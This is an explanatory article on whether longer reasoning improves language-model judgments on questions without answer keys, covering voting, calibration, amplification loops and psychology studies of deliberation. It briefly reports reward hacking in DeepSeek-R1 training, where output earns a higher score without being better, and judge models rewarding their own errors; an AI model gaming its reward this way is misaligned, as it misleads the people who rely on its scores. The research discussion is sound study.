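# Does longer reasoning improve AI verdicts on questions that cannot be checked?

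## Reasoning at length, open questions and how verdicts are scored

A reasoning model is a language model that generates working before it answers, sometimes at far greater length than the answer itself. This has brought large gains in mathematics and programming, where someone can check the result. But people also ask these models for judgments that nobody can check on the spot, such as whether an argument is sound, which of two research plans deserves the money, or how likely an event is. The gains in mathematics don't imply that more reasoning improves those judgments too. Whether it does matters for training as well as for use, since a developer could train a model to give straight away the judgments it reached after long reasoning.

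*Deliberation* is the text a model generates to reason about a question before it answers, and a *reasoning trace* is the written record of one stretch of deliberation. The *verdict* is the model's final judgment, which can be a choice, a rating or a probability. A *first verdict* is the one the same model gives with little or no deliberation. *Test-time compute* is the computation spent on answering a question rather than on training the model.

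### What happens before the answer

According to OpenAI's developer documentation, its models use hidden reasoning tokens to break a request down and consider several approaches, and may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. A setting called *reasoning effort* controls how much a model deliberates, on a scale that can run from "none" to "max". The newest models no longer accept the whole scale. GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests set to "none", so the closest it can come to a first verdict is one given after a little deliberation.

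Anthropic's models have a similar effort setting, but it controls reasoning less tightly. *Steering thinking*, from Anthropic, explains that the model determines for each request whether to deliberate and for how long, and that no effort level guarantees any deliberation. In Anthropic's tests, asking for a direct answer failed to stop Claude Fable 5.2 from deliberating at medium effort and above. Because the setting only affects how much the model tends to reason, an experimenter who compares "low" with "max" has to check the token counts to learn how much more reasoning took place.

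Longer reasoning helps with mathematics partly because it gives the model more computation. Lilian Weng's review *Why We Think* (2025) notes that a standard model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it generates, so an answer given after two thousand tokens of working gets about two thousand times as much computation as a one-word answer given at once. The working also holds intermediate results that later steps can use and check, for example by substituting a candidate root back into an equation.

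The rest of the answer lies in training. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. The model produced sixteen attempts at each question. An automatic check compared each final answer with the known one or, for code, ran the program against test cases. Attempts in the required format earned a further reward. The training then subtracted the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. If four of the sixteen answers are right, and we ignore the format reward, the average is 0.25. Each right attempt then gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the model more likely to produce text like the right attempts and less likely to produce text like the wrong ones.

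That reward did not depend on length, yet the reasoning traces grew steadily longer, and the model began to interrupt its own derivations with "wait" and redo them. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Longer reasoning became more common because it led to right answers more often on those questions. The reward relied on an answer key, and no such key exists for judging whether a critique is fair.

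### One long chain or many samples

More test-time compute can mean quite different procedures, and Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, object to lumping them together as a single "budget". A model can extend one chain of reasoning. It can also produce many complete chains independently, after which some rule combines them into one answer. (Search methods are a further variety: they score unfinished chains and extend only the promising ones.)

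The simplest way to combine several chains of reasoning is to vote on their answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled forty chains per question, ignored the reasoning and took the most common final answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model on a set of grade-school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. They hypothesized that reasoning can go wrong in many ways, which tend to lead to different answers, while sound reasoning leads to the same one. Voting also helped R1-Zero, which reached 86.7% on the AIME with it.

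A single chain of reasoning that starts from a misreading has to correct itself with no rival chain to compare against, and revision can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Independent samples avoid this, but the result then depends on the rule that combines them. Voting requires answers that a program can match exactly, so it suits numbers and multiple choice but not a page of philosophical criticism. The usual substitute is a *judge model*, a language model that rates or compares pieces of work. As Hariri and colleagues point out, judge models tend to favour an answer for its position in the prompt or its length, and picking the top-scoring candidate from a growing pool can select for the judge's mistakes.

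Researchers in this area use "scaling" for any relation between computation and performance, including a negative one. *Inverse scaling* means that performance falls as a resource, here the length of reasoning, increases. *Overthinking* is reasoning beyond the point where it helps, whether it lowers accuracy or only wastes computation.

### Questions without an answer key

From here on, an *open question* is one for which nobody can check the model's verdict against a correct answer at the time the model gives it.

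*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) includes an argument that claims to derive an "ought" from an "is". Its first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and its second is that all of her beliefs are true. It concludes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critic replies that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three expert raters gave this reply an overall score between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, presumably because a report of what somebody believes is still a description. Another critic replies that the "ought" is in the second premise, because saying that all her beliefs are true includes saying that we ought to do whatever she believes we ought to do. The same raters gave that reply between 0.95 and 1. The two critiques look similar, so a judge has to reason about the argument to tell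 which is better.

In the next example, a funder has money for one of two competent research proposals on the same disease. The verdict is a choice between them, and it depends on both facts, such as whether anyone has tried a method, and judgments about what is worth knowing.

The last example is a forecast of how likely a central bank is to cut its interest rate by June. Nobody can check the probability today. By July everybody will know whether the bank cut the rate, but a single outcome doesn't show whether, say, 70% was the right probability. The critique may never be checked against an outcome. The proposals might be partly checked, because if only the funded project runs, we can see how it turned out but not whether the rejected one would have done better.

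Cooper and colleagues use a narrower category, "conceptual" questions, which have neither an accessible true answer nor a widely accepted method for finding one, but on which people can make progress by argument. The forecast falls outside this category. They also observe that philosophers have settled few of their large disputes, yet people on both sides often agree that a given argument is important. Asking whether utilitarianism is true may therefore be hopeless as a test item, but it is more tractable to ask whether a particular objection works against a particular defence of it.

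### The amplification loop

If deliberation improves a model's verdicts, a developer can train the model to give the deliberated verdicts immediately, then let the retrained model deliberate again from its better starting point. This kind of training is one form of *distillation*. A longer procedure such as deliberation counts as an *amplifier* if it reliably improves on the model's first verdicts, and the loop improves nothing unless it does.

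The idea worked first in board games. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) called it expert iteration and tried it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The slow "expert" was a search program that ran 10,000 simulated games before each move. The fast "apprentice" was a neural network that learned to predict the expert's moves without searching. After training, the network alone was about as strong as the search it had copied, winning 87 of 162 games. To complete the loop, the researchers used the network to guide a new search, which beat the original in 97% of games. The guidance made searching twice as slow, but the extra time does not explain the result, because giving the original search twice as many simulations raised its win rate only to 56%.

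DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero applied the same cycle to Go, starting from random play. Its network learned from self-play to predict both the next move and the eventual winner (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo Zero*, 2017). DeepMind recombined each updated network with the search to produce slightly better games to learn from, then repeated the process. After three days, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

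Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, generalized this approach in his post *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017). He proposed replacing the game search with any procedure that calls a weak model many times to reach a more intelligent judgment, and named "think longer" as a candidate. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) developed one version, iterated amplification. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly, which makes it a better assistant for the next round.

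Unlike the games, iterated amplification has no external objective. Every game of Go ends with a winner, and that result keeps correcting the network's estimates of who is ahead. When Christiano reposted his essay on the forum LessWrong in 2019, Charlie Steiner commented that somebody wins a simulated game even if both players move at random, and that iterated amplification has no such signal. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was in a real sense "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable.

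The 2018 experiments by Christiano and colleagues give some reason to think that a loop can work without the final score. They used five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The model never trained on the true answers, yet it learned almost as fast as a model that did. But a hand-written program replaced the person, and it always split the questions correctly. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real questions. In a loop over verdicts on critiques or proposals, deliberation replaces that program. Any error it adds becomes part of the next first verdict, and there is no final score to correct it.

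### Stand-ins for the truth

Answers to open questions can't be checked, so researchers testing whether deliberation improves them have to score something else, a *stand-in label*. Every such label leaves something out, and what it leaves out varies from label to label.

The cleanest way to score verdicts is to use questions whose answers the experimenter already knows. An experimenter can insert a flaw into a sound argument, or disguise a solved problem as an open one, and then score the model's verdict exactly. However, inserted flaws are limited to those someone thought of. A model may also notice where the text was changed, or do well simply by being suspicious, and neither skill would help much in finding a subtle mistake that nobody planted.

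Labelled comparisons, which pair two pieces of work and mark the better one, are easier to collect in bulk. The mark may record a person's preference or another model's. When DeepSeek needed a reward for general helpfulness, where no rule could check the answer, it had an earlier model judge each pair of responses four times in random order. It kept 66,000 pairs, all with a clear gap in score, and the better and worse responses were of comparable length overall. These precautions are sensible, but dropping the near-ties also removes the cases that most resemble a choice between two competent proposals. *DeepSeek-R1* reports using preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of training, because longer use risked reward hacking, in which output earns a higher score without being better.

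Agreement with experts is a deeper measure but takes more work. For a short text, one rating in Cooper and colleagues' dataset took about five to fifteen minutes. When raters differed widely, they discussed the case, and one could add a revised rating if the other had noticed something. Still, Emery Cooper gave 946 of the 1,458 ratings and five others gave the rest, so agreement with the dataset is largely agreement with one careful philosopher. If deliberation led a model to a point that the experts had missed, its score would go down. A model could also raise its score by recognizing style, because the long critiques that Cooper and colleagues wrote themselves are almost always strong.

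Resolved forecasts are the most trustworthy of these kinds of evidence, because later outcomes don't depend on anyone's opinion. But outcomes can take years to arrive. Christiano and colleagues give the example of judging economic policy by several years of growth, and call such feedback very slow to learn from. Outcomes are also noisy, since an event correctly given a 70% chance still fails to happen three times in ten. And skill at forecasting interest rates may not carry over to spotting a bad premise in an argument.

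That leaves internal coherence, which can be checked without an outside label. The probabilities a model gives for an event happening and not happening should add up to one, and its choice between two proposals should stay the same when their order changes. Agreement among repeated samples, which Wang and colleagues use to choose an answer by vote, is a partial test of coherence. Incoherence proves that something is wrong, but coherence is only weak evidence that a verdict is right. A model that answers 0.5 to every yes-or-no question passes the addition test, and forty samples could all accept the bad critique for the same bad reason.

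### The Brier score

Forecasts need a score that reflects confidence as well as direction. The usual one is the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the forecasts. Lower scores are better.

If a type of event happens 70% of the time, a forecaster who always says 0.7 is off by 0.3 when it happens and by 0.7 when it does not, so the expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A forecaster who always says 0.9 has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Both always predict that the event is more likely than not, so both favour the correct outcome 70% of the time. But the overconfident forecaster scores worse, and no better than someone who always says 0.5, who also scores 0.25.

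In general, if the event happens with frequency q and the forecaster always says p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term comes from uncertainty that forecasters cannot avoid unless they can tell one such event from another. The first term penalizes poor *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and how often the forecaster is right. It is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters get the best expected score by being honest about their uncertainty.

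Besides fixing calibration, deliberation could lower the score by separating likelier events from less likely ones. Suppose half the events have a 90% chance and half have a 50% chance. A model whose reasoning distinguishes the two groups, and which forecasts 0.9 and 0.5 accordingly, has an expected score of 0.17, instead of the 0.21 it would get by forecasting 0.7 for every event. Reasoning can also raise the score through *belief entrenchment*, a tendency for reasoning to move a belief further in the direction it already leaned. If a model starts at 0.7 and its reasoning moves it to 0.9 on every one of these events, its forecasts get worse, even though it still considers the same outcomes more likely.

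That kind of damage is hard to see in a small sample. The forecaster who says 0.9 beats the one who says 0.7 on seven events in ten. The gap of 0.04 in their average scores reaches twice its standard error only after about 84 independent questions, so a comparison on thirty resolved forecasts would often miss it.

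## Theory: when more thinking should improve a verdict

A model that deliberates about a critique or a proposal without searching for anything ends with the same evidence it started with, because its prompt and weights don't change. If its later verdict is better than its first, the improvement must come from something the model didn't use in its first verdict.

### What thinking can add without new evidence

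Some conclusions follow from the question but take several steps to reach, and a one-word answer leaves a model little computation for those steps. Two examples are the "ought" hidden in the argument about Aunt Dahlia and a forecast that depends on how many times the central bank meets before June.

Deliberation can also average out noise. Models choose their words partly at random, so one model can give different verdicts on the same question. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into bias, the distance between its average answer and the right one, and variance, the scatter of its answers around that average. They sampled OpenAI's o4-mini 320 times on each question in GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, and averaged its stated probabilities over groups of up to 32 samples. Doubling the group size halved the variance and left the bias unchanged.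 A single long chain of reasoning might also average out some noise if it approaches the question from several directions and compares the results.

More thinking may also help a model recall a fact or an objection that it has learned but that doesn't come up when it answers at once. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), GPT-5 answered 20.1% of a set of short factual questions correctly without reasoning and 41.4% after an average of 477 reasoning tokens, and its rate of wrong answers fell. Gemini 2.5 Flash also got more right with reasoning (22.4%, up from 12.6%), but its wrong answers rose from 29.1% to 48.1%, so a good part of its gain came from attempting more questions. Once reasoning was on, adding more of it was not yet effective for questions like these, which is the finding the paper's title refers to.

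### How thinking can fail

Averaging can't remove a mistake that every sample makes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, although at least one of them had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. The best single model scored 90.5%, but someone without the answers wouldn't know which model to trust.

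Using different models helps only as far as their mistakes differ. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that choosing answers by agreement across models worked better than using one model's vote over its own samples, and attributes this to the models' less correlated errors. But models can agree for reasons that have nothing to do with the question. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) gave models strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. The strings gave no reason to prefer any letter, yet the choices of some pairs of models had correlations as high as 0.35.

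Early commitment is a problem in a single chain of reasoning because the model has to correct its own misreadings. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues cite earlier research in which models without outside feedback often rationalized their errors instead of detecting them. R1-Zero did learn to redo its derivations, but in a setting where successful revisions earned a reward.

Longer reasoning can also lead a model to favour arguments that merely sound good. A model that reasons at length generates arguments and relies on whichever it finds most convincing, which works only if convincing arguments tend to be right. The more arguments it generates, the more likely it is that one is persuasive but wrong, as when a judge model chooses from a growing pool. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports a related failure on a prediction task, where longer reasoning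 led models to rely less on reasonable prior assumptions and more on plausible but misleading features of the data.

### Nine votes on easy and misleading questions

A small calculation shows how noise and bias interact. Suppose every question has two possible answers. Call a question easy if one sample is right 60% of the time, and misleading if one sample is right only 40% of the time. Now take nine independent samples and go with the majority. On an easy question, the chance that at least five of the nine are right is

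Σ C(9, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(9−k), for k = 5 to 9, which is about 0.73.

On a misleading question, 0.6 and 0.4 change places and the answer is about 0.27. The vote contains no insight into either question. It just makes the model's more common answer more likely to win, whether or not that answer is right. The overall effect therefore depends on the mix:

| Share of easy questions | One sample | Nine votes | Unlimited votes |
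| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 54% | 59% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 48% | 45% | 40% |

The break-even point is at half only because 60% and 40% are equally far from 50%. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, proved that with other values accuracy can rise and then fall as the number of samples grows. For example, if one sample is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 45% on the other half, accuracy rises from 67.5% with one sample to just under 70% with five, then declines towards 50%. Chen and colleagues saw this pattern when they took a vote among GPT-3.5's answers to high-school physics questions. A trial with five samples can therefore be quite misleading about accuracy with fifty.

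The last column of the table is an instance of a theorem in *Odds Law* (2026), which states that with enough votes, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the share of cases in which a single vote is wrong more often than right. Extra votes also lose their value quickly when errors are correlated. *Odds Law* calculates that at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand votes are about as steady as ten independent ones.

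### What this model leaves out about a single chain

The calculation assumes that each sample's chance of being right is fixed. Reasoning can change that chance, which is the main reason to hope that deliberation will improve verdicts more than voting does. If a model finds the step it had missed, it becomes likely to answer correctly a question it would otherwise usually get wrong.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, changing nothing else. Each model answered every problem eight times, on three sets of mathematics problems and two multiple-choice tests. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the share of problems that the models got right in fewer than half of their attempts fell from 36.9% without reasoning to 13.6% with it, a drop that voting could not have achieved. But the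 remaining errors were harder to correct by voting, because the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched rose in all ten comparisons. For the larger model on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, it rose from 30% to 49%. The rise also appeared when Althoubi compared only problems that both modes had got wrong at least twice, so it isn't just a result of reasoning solving the easier problems and leaving the hardest.

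The voting model also leaves out the length of a chain. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) kept models reasoning by adding the word "Wait" each time they would have stopped. On grade-school math problems, the accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as its reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. Its answers also became much more varied. Splitting the same 16,000 tokens among independent chains and taking a vote raised accuracy by about 10 points over the model's normal reasoning.

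Ghosal and colleagues argue that even the early gain is largely an illusion. They treat the model's answers as a bell curve centred at a distance d from the best answer, and the reward as another bell curve centred on the best answer. If the variances of the two curves add up to s, the average reward is proportional to e^(−d²/2s)/√s, which is highest when s = d². So a model whose typical answer is far off can earn a higher average reward simply by scattering its answers more widely, because more of them land near the best answer. Once s exceeds d², more scatter lowers the average reward.

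This shows only that scatter could produce a rise and fall. Arithmetic problems don't give partial credit for close answers, and the first few "Waits" may have led the model to fix real mistakes. The experiments also tested only small models on mathematics, and they forced the models to continue, which is different from letting them decide that they need to.

Hägele and colleagues looked at that second case. For each GPQA question, they compared samples with more reasoning than the median to those with less. Accuracy was similar in both groups, but variance made up a clearly larger share of the error in the longer one. They call this share "incoherence". Longer reasoning may make answers less consistent, or models may reason for longer when an attempt is already going wrong. The effect of requesting more reasoning suggests the second explanation, because larger budgets improved accuracy and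 slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

Althoubi suggests that the results may fit together because reasoning of normal length makes a model's answers more consistent, while forcing the model to reason longer makes them vary more again. On an open question, however, researchers can observe only how much the answers vary, because measuring bias requires a known right answer.

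### When deliberation counts as an amplifier

For deliberation to serve as an amplifier, deliberated verdicts must be better than first verdicts on average across the training questions. The model must also be able to detect when they are better without access to the correct answers.

If deliberation helps on average, the simplest rule is to accept every deliberated verdict, including the ones that got worse. The model then doesn't have to distinguish good changes from bad ones. The developer still needs evidence that deliberation helps on average, which will usually come from similar questions with known answers.

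Deliberation that hurts on average could still be useful to a model that could identify when to rely on it. In the mix with 40% easy questions, voting on everything lowers accuracy from 48% to 45%, but voting only on the easy questions would raise it to 53%. However, the votes don't show which questions are easy. A six-to-three split is as likely on a misleading question as on an easy one, and the only difference is which side is right.

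Denisov-Blanch and colleagues took 25 samples from each of five open models on yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. They tried five rules for combining the samples, including weighting by stated confidence. None consistently beat a single sample, and on the questions about future events every rule did about as well as chance. Confidence was about as closely related to how much the models agreed as to whether they were right.

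They go too far in concluding that combining samples works only where something can check the answers, because the vote that improved PaLM's mathematics by 18 points used no checker. Their own figures suggest a simpler explanation, that voting works wherever the model's most common answer is usually right. We need an answer key only to find out whether it is. On one set of mathematics problems, the most common answer was wrong only 4% to 26% of the time, depending on the model.

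### Recognizing a good answer and producing one

A model might also improve without outside help if it is better at recognizing good answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Mind the Gap*. They let a model produce many answers, score them itself and discard those with low scores. The generation-verification gap is the average quality of the remaining answers minus the average quality of all the answers.

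Suppose a model is right 30% of the time, and approves 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Right answers then make up 0.24/(0.24 + 0.28), or 46%, of the answers it approves, a gap of 16 points over the original 30%. If it approved right and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be zero. Training on the approved answers improves the model by at least the gap, minus whatever the training fails to reproduce. Selection can only help if the answers vary in quality.

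In Song and colleagues' tests of 2024 models, the gap varied widely by task. On trivia it was below one point, even for a model that answered 41% of the questions correctly, presumably because checking a fact requires the same knowledge as stating it. The same model solved 9% of small sudoku puzzles and had a gap of 17 points on them, but smaller models had almost none. On grade-school mathematics, the gap nearly vanished after two or three rounds of training. The models' answers also became less varied, which Song and colleagues think may be because the models converged on wrong answers to some questions.

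It isn't obvious which of these tasks a verdict resembles. Checking whether a critique deserves a score of 0.9 looks much like deciding what score it deserves, which suggests that the gap between finding an answer and checking it is close to zero, as with trivia. But a verdict can come with reasons, and some reasons are easier to recognize than to find. Once someone points out that an argument's second premise hides an "ought", that is easy to confirm. More thinking is most likely to improve verdicts on questions like that one.

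Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) studied the limits of this kind of self-training in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. A model that learns only from its own outputs can't acquire information it didn't have, but it can "sharpen", which means becoming more likely to give the answers it already ranks highest by some measure of its own, such as the probability it assigns them. Huang and colleagues proved that any method that works by sampling the model and reading those probabilities needs more samples when the model produces its top-ranked answer less often. If that answer turns up once in a thousand attempts, finding it takes on the order of a thousand samples.

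Sharpening improves the model only if its ranking is good. In the voting example, a model trained on its own majority answers would end up in the last column of the table, at 70% accuracy in one mix and 40% in another. In the second mix, the model would become completely consistent but less accurate than when it started.

This result does not rule out gains from working out what the premises imply. Those consequences aren't new information in the relevant sense, and Huang and colleagues describe self-improvement as a matter of computation. However, they cite research showing that training can't compress step-by-step computation into an immediate answer, and they contrast this with parallel sampling, which their own method does compress. That would limit distillation. A model could learn to give less noisy first verdicts, but a verdict that depends on forty successive steps would still need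 most of them. In practice, shortcuts can replace a lot of computation, as when the Hex network matched a search of 10,000 simulated games.

### The transfer hypothesis

On a rival account, reasoning helps because of how developers trained it. They scored the answers of models like R1-Zero against an answer key, and the models learned when to start again, what to check and when to stop. A model judging the merits of a research proposal would apply the same habits, but it would never have learned which of them lead to better judgments. The gains might then fail to transfer, even if the reasoning looked careful.

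The sudoku result offers some support. Checking a completed grid is easy, yet most models couldn't do it well enough to improve. Song and colleagues suspect that the models' training included plenty of checked mathematics but few checked sudokus. If skill at checking is that specific, assessing arguments may need separate training. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that voting failed on forecasts, but this is weaker support because they tested ways of combining answers, not the effect of reasoning training.

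Training on answer keys can't account for every gain, though, because voting over reasoning chains helped PaLM in 2022, before developers trained models this way. Open questions also contain parts that resemble checkable ones. Whether a conclusion follows from its premises is a matter of logic, even in ethics, and forecasts often involve arithmetic. A direct test would be to measure how much deliberation improves a model's verdicts on open questions, train the model only on checkable problems, and then measure again.

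### What each account predicts

The accounts predict different patterns in the three kinds of evidence that come closest to open questions.

| If deliberation mainly… | Judge models on labelled pairs | Agreement with experts' ratings | Forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| works out consequences | Gains where a flaw takes several steps to find, none on matters of taste | Gains on faulty inferences, especially in long arguments | Gains where the probability depends on a calculation or a series of conditions |
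| averages out noise | More consistent verdicts, but better ones only where the model was usually right | Ratings settle on the model's own average view | Better Brier scores, up to the limit that bias sets |
| recalls what the model knows | Gains on pairs that turn on facts, levelling off early | Gains where the decisive objection is a familiar one | Gains from precedents and base rates, levelling off early |
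| defends its first view or favours persuasive arguments | More confidence and more missed flaws | Ratings that are too high for polished critiques | Probabilities closer to 0 or 1, and worse Brier scores |
| applies habits learned from answer keys | Gains on mathematics and code, few elsewhere | Little or no gain | Little gain, unless training included resolved forecasts |

Averaging is safer for forecasts than for choices. A majority of nine votes can do worse than a single vote, but the average of several probabilities never has a worse Brier score than those probabilities have on average. For the event with a 70% chance, forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 each have an expected Brier score of 0.25, while their average, 0.7, has a better expected score of 0.21. Better Brier scores after deliberation could therefore mean only that the model's forecasts became less erratic.

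Labelled pairs have a different weakness. If another model supplied the labels, any bias it shares with the judge would count as accuracy, and a judge that reasoned its way out of that bias would score lower. Experts' ratings are less exposed to this problem, so they better test whether a model favours arguments that merely sound good. Early commitment should make the direction of later changes predictable from the first verdict. A reasoner without it would satisfy the martingale property, meaning that its first verdict would not predict which way further thought would move it.

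Comparing one long chain with nine short ones that use the same total number of tokens would help to separate the explanations. If the average of the short chains does as well as the long one, reducing noise is enough to explain the gain. If the long chain does better, it probably worked out or recalled something that the short ones didn't.

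## Studies of people: when deliberation helps or harms judgment

The idea that reasoning can harm a judgment comes from psychology, mostly from three sets of experiments. In each, people who thought or wrote about a question did worse than people who didn't. Researchers have since repeated two of the three on a large scale, and only one of the two effects replicated.

### Reasons for liking jam

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 college students taste five strawberry jams and rate how much they liked each one. Trained experts had ranked the jams from first to 45th on a longer list. Before rating them, half the students wrote why they liked or disliked each jam, while the rest wrote why they had chosen their university major. In Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel's teaching version of the procedure, the experimenter throws these sheets away, and a second experimenter, who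 doesn't know which group a student is in, collects the ratings.

Students' ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking if they had not analysed their reasons and 0.11 if they had, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Wilson and Schooler argue that people asked for reasons focus on features that are easy to name, such as chunkiness, and give them too much weight. They found a similar effect when 243 students chose college courses. Some of those students had to evaluate every attribute of every course instead of giving reasons. They also moved away from expert opinion, because their judgments became more moderate and separated the good courses less clearly from the bad.

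The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks list several weaknesses of the jam study in *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an article for the MIT Press Reader. The students' ratings closely matched the reasons they had written, possibly because they wanted to look consistent. Most of them also tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they were explaining remembered tastes. In an early version, five people wrote their reasons right after tasting each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but that is too few people to settle anything. Agreement with experts is also a questionable measure of good judgment here, because a student who decides on reflection that she prefers the 45th-ranked jam isn't obviously wrong about what she likes.

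### Describing a face

Schooler had reported a related effect on memory a year earlier, which psychologists call verbal overshadowing. He and Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a staged bank robbery and had half of them describe the robber in writing. Those people were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up than people who had done an unrelated writing task.

In *Registered replication report*, Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment in 31 laboratories, using a protocol that Schooler helped to develop. Participants watched the 44-second video, spent five minutes either describing the robber or listing countries and their capitals, worked on a crossword for twenty minutes, and then looked at eight faces. Describing the robber lowered correct identifications by only 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about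 1 to 7. The effect was distinguishable from zero only when the researchers pooled the laboratories' results.

During the project, one laboratory noticed that the protocol had the tasks in the wrong order. In the original study, the description came after the delay, just before the line-up. Twenty-two laboratories ran the experiment again in that order. This time the overall drop was 16 points, and all 22 laboratories found a drop.

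Verbal overshadowing is real, though its cause is uncertain. Among people who made a mistake, those who had described the robber were more likely to say he wasn't there and less likely to pick an innocent face. Writing a description may distort the memory of a face, or it may only make people more reluctant to choose anyone. The robber was in every line-up, so reluctance alone would lower the score. Alogna and colleagues suggest adding line-ups without him to tell the two explanations apart.

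### The claim that distraction beats thinking

The psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis went further and argued that people should leave complicated choices to unconscious thought. In *On Making the Right Choice*, Dijksterhuis, Bos and colleagues (2006) gave participants twelve facts about each of four imaginary cars. The best car had nine favourable facts and the worst had three. One group then thought about the cars for four minutes while another solved anagrams. In the anagram group, 60% chose the best car, compared with 25% in the thinking group, which is the rate expected from guessing. With only four facts per car, the thinkers did well.

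Dijksterhuis and colleagues explained this by the small capacity of conscious thought, and saw no reason why the result should not extend to political or managerial decisions. But each group had only 18 to 22 people. No group chose immediately, so even a reliable difference would not have shown whether distraction improved the choices or deliberation made them worse.

Other psychologists struggled to reproduce the effect. *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making* (Acker) pooled 17 experiments and found little evidence for it. In 2011 Dijksterhuis and others who believed in the effect published a meta-analysis that found a small effect overall and identified conditions that made it larger. *On making the right choice* (Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues, 2015) then tested 399 students in an experiment designed to meet those conditions. Each student made one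 choice after deliberating and another after three minutes of word-search puzzles. The students chose the best option 58.2% of the time after deliberating and 61.9% after the puzzles, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Nieuwenstein and colleagues also collected 61 published comparisons of distraction with deliberation. Twelve significantly favoured distraction, four significantly favoured deliberation and 45 showed no significant difference. On average, distraction had an advantage of 0.15 standard deviations, but the significant results in its favour came from the smaller, less precise studies. After a correction for unpublished results, the advantage shrank to 0.02, with a confidence interval that included zero. In a 2014 commentary, Dijksterhuis, van Knippenberg and colleagues had accused Newell and Shanks, who doubted the effect, of sampling the literature in a biased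 way. That complaint is harder to make against Nieuwenstein and colleagues, who searched for every published study that used the task.

Students who could stop whenever they liked took 23 seconds on average and did about as well (57% correct) as students who had to deliberate for three minutes (59%). The students were working from memory because the facts were no longer on the screen, so they may have had little more to think about.

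### Discussion and revision

The best evidence that deliberation helps people comes from groups. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2018) asked an audience of 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, and some then formed groups of five, which had a minute to agree on each answer. The average of all the first answers had 52% less error than individual estimates. The groups' answers, when averaged, had roughly half the error of the whole crowd's average, and combining just four group answers was more accurate than averaging thousands of individual ones.

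The most common account was that group members had shared arguments and reasoned together (WBGO, 2018), rather than all copying the most confident person, which could have made their answers worse. Some groups did drift towards whoever was least willing to change position. The questions were all about facts, so the result may not extend to matters of judgment.

The benefit could come from pooling knowledge, since five people know different things and each can supply evidence that the others lack. One model, or several samples from it, can't do this in the same way. But Stafford, in *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*, points to a 2025 preprint by Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues that attributes the groups' success to breaking problems into parts, which a model can do alone. For example, one person can estimate a building's height by estimating the height of one floor and multiplying by the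 number of floors.

The Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, is meant to let experts exchange reasons without social pressure. Experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and often its reasons, and then answer again over several rounds. In Rowe and Wright's 1999 review of the research, Delphi groups beat simple averages of independent judgments in most comparisons. But Delphi, too, gives each expert something new to consider between the first answer and the last.

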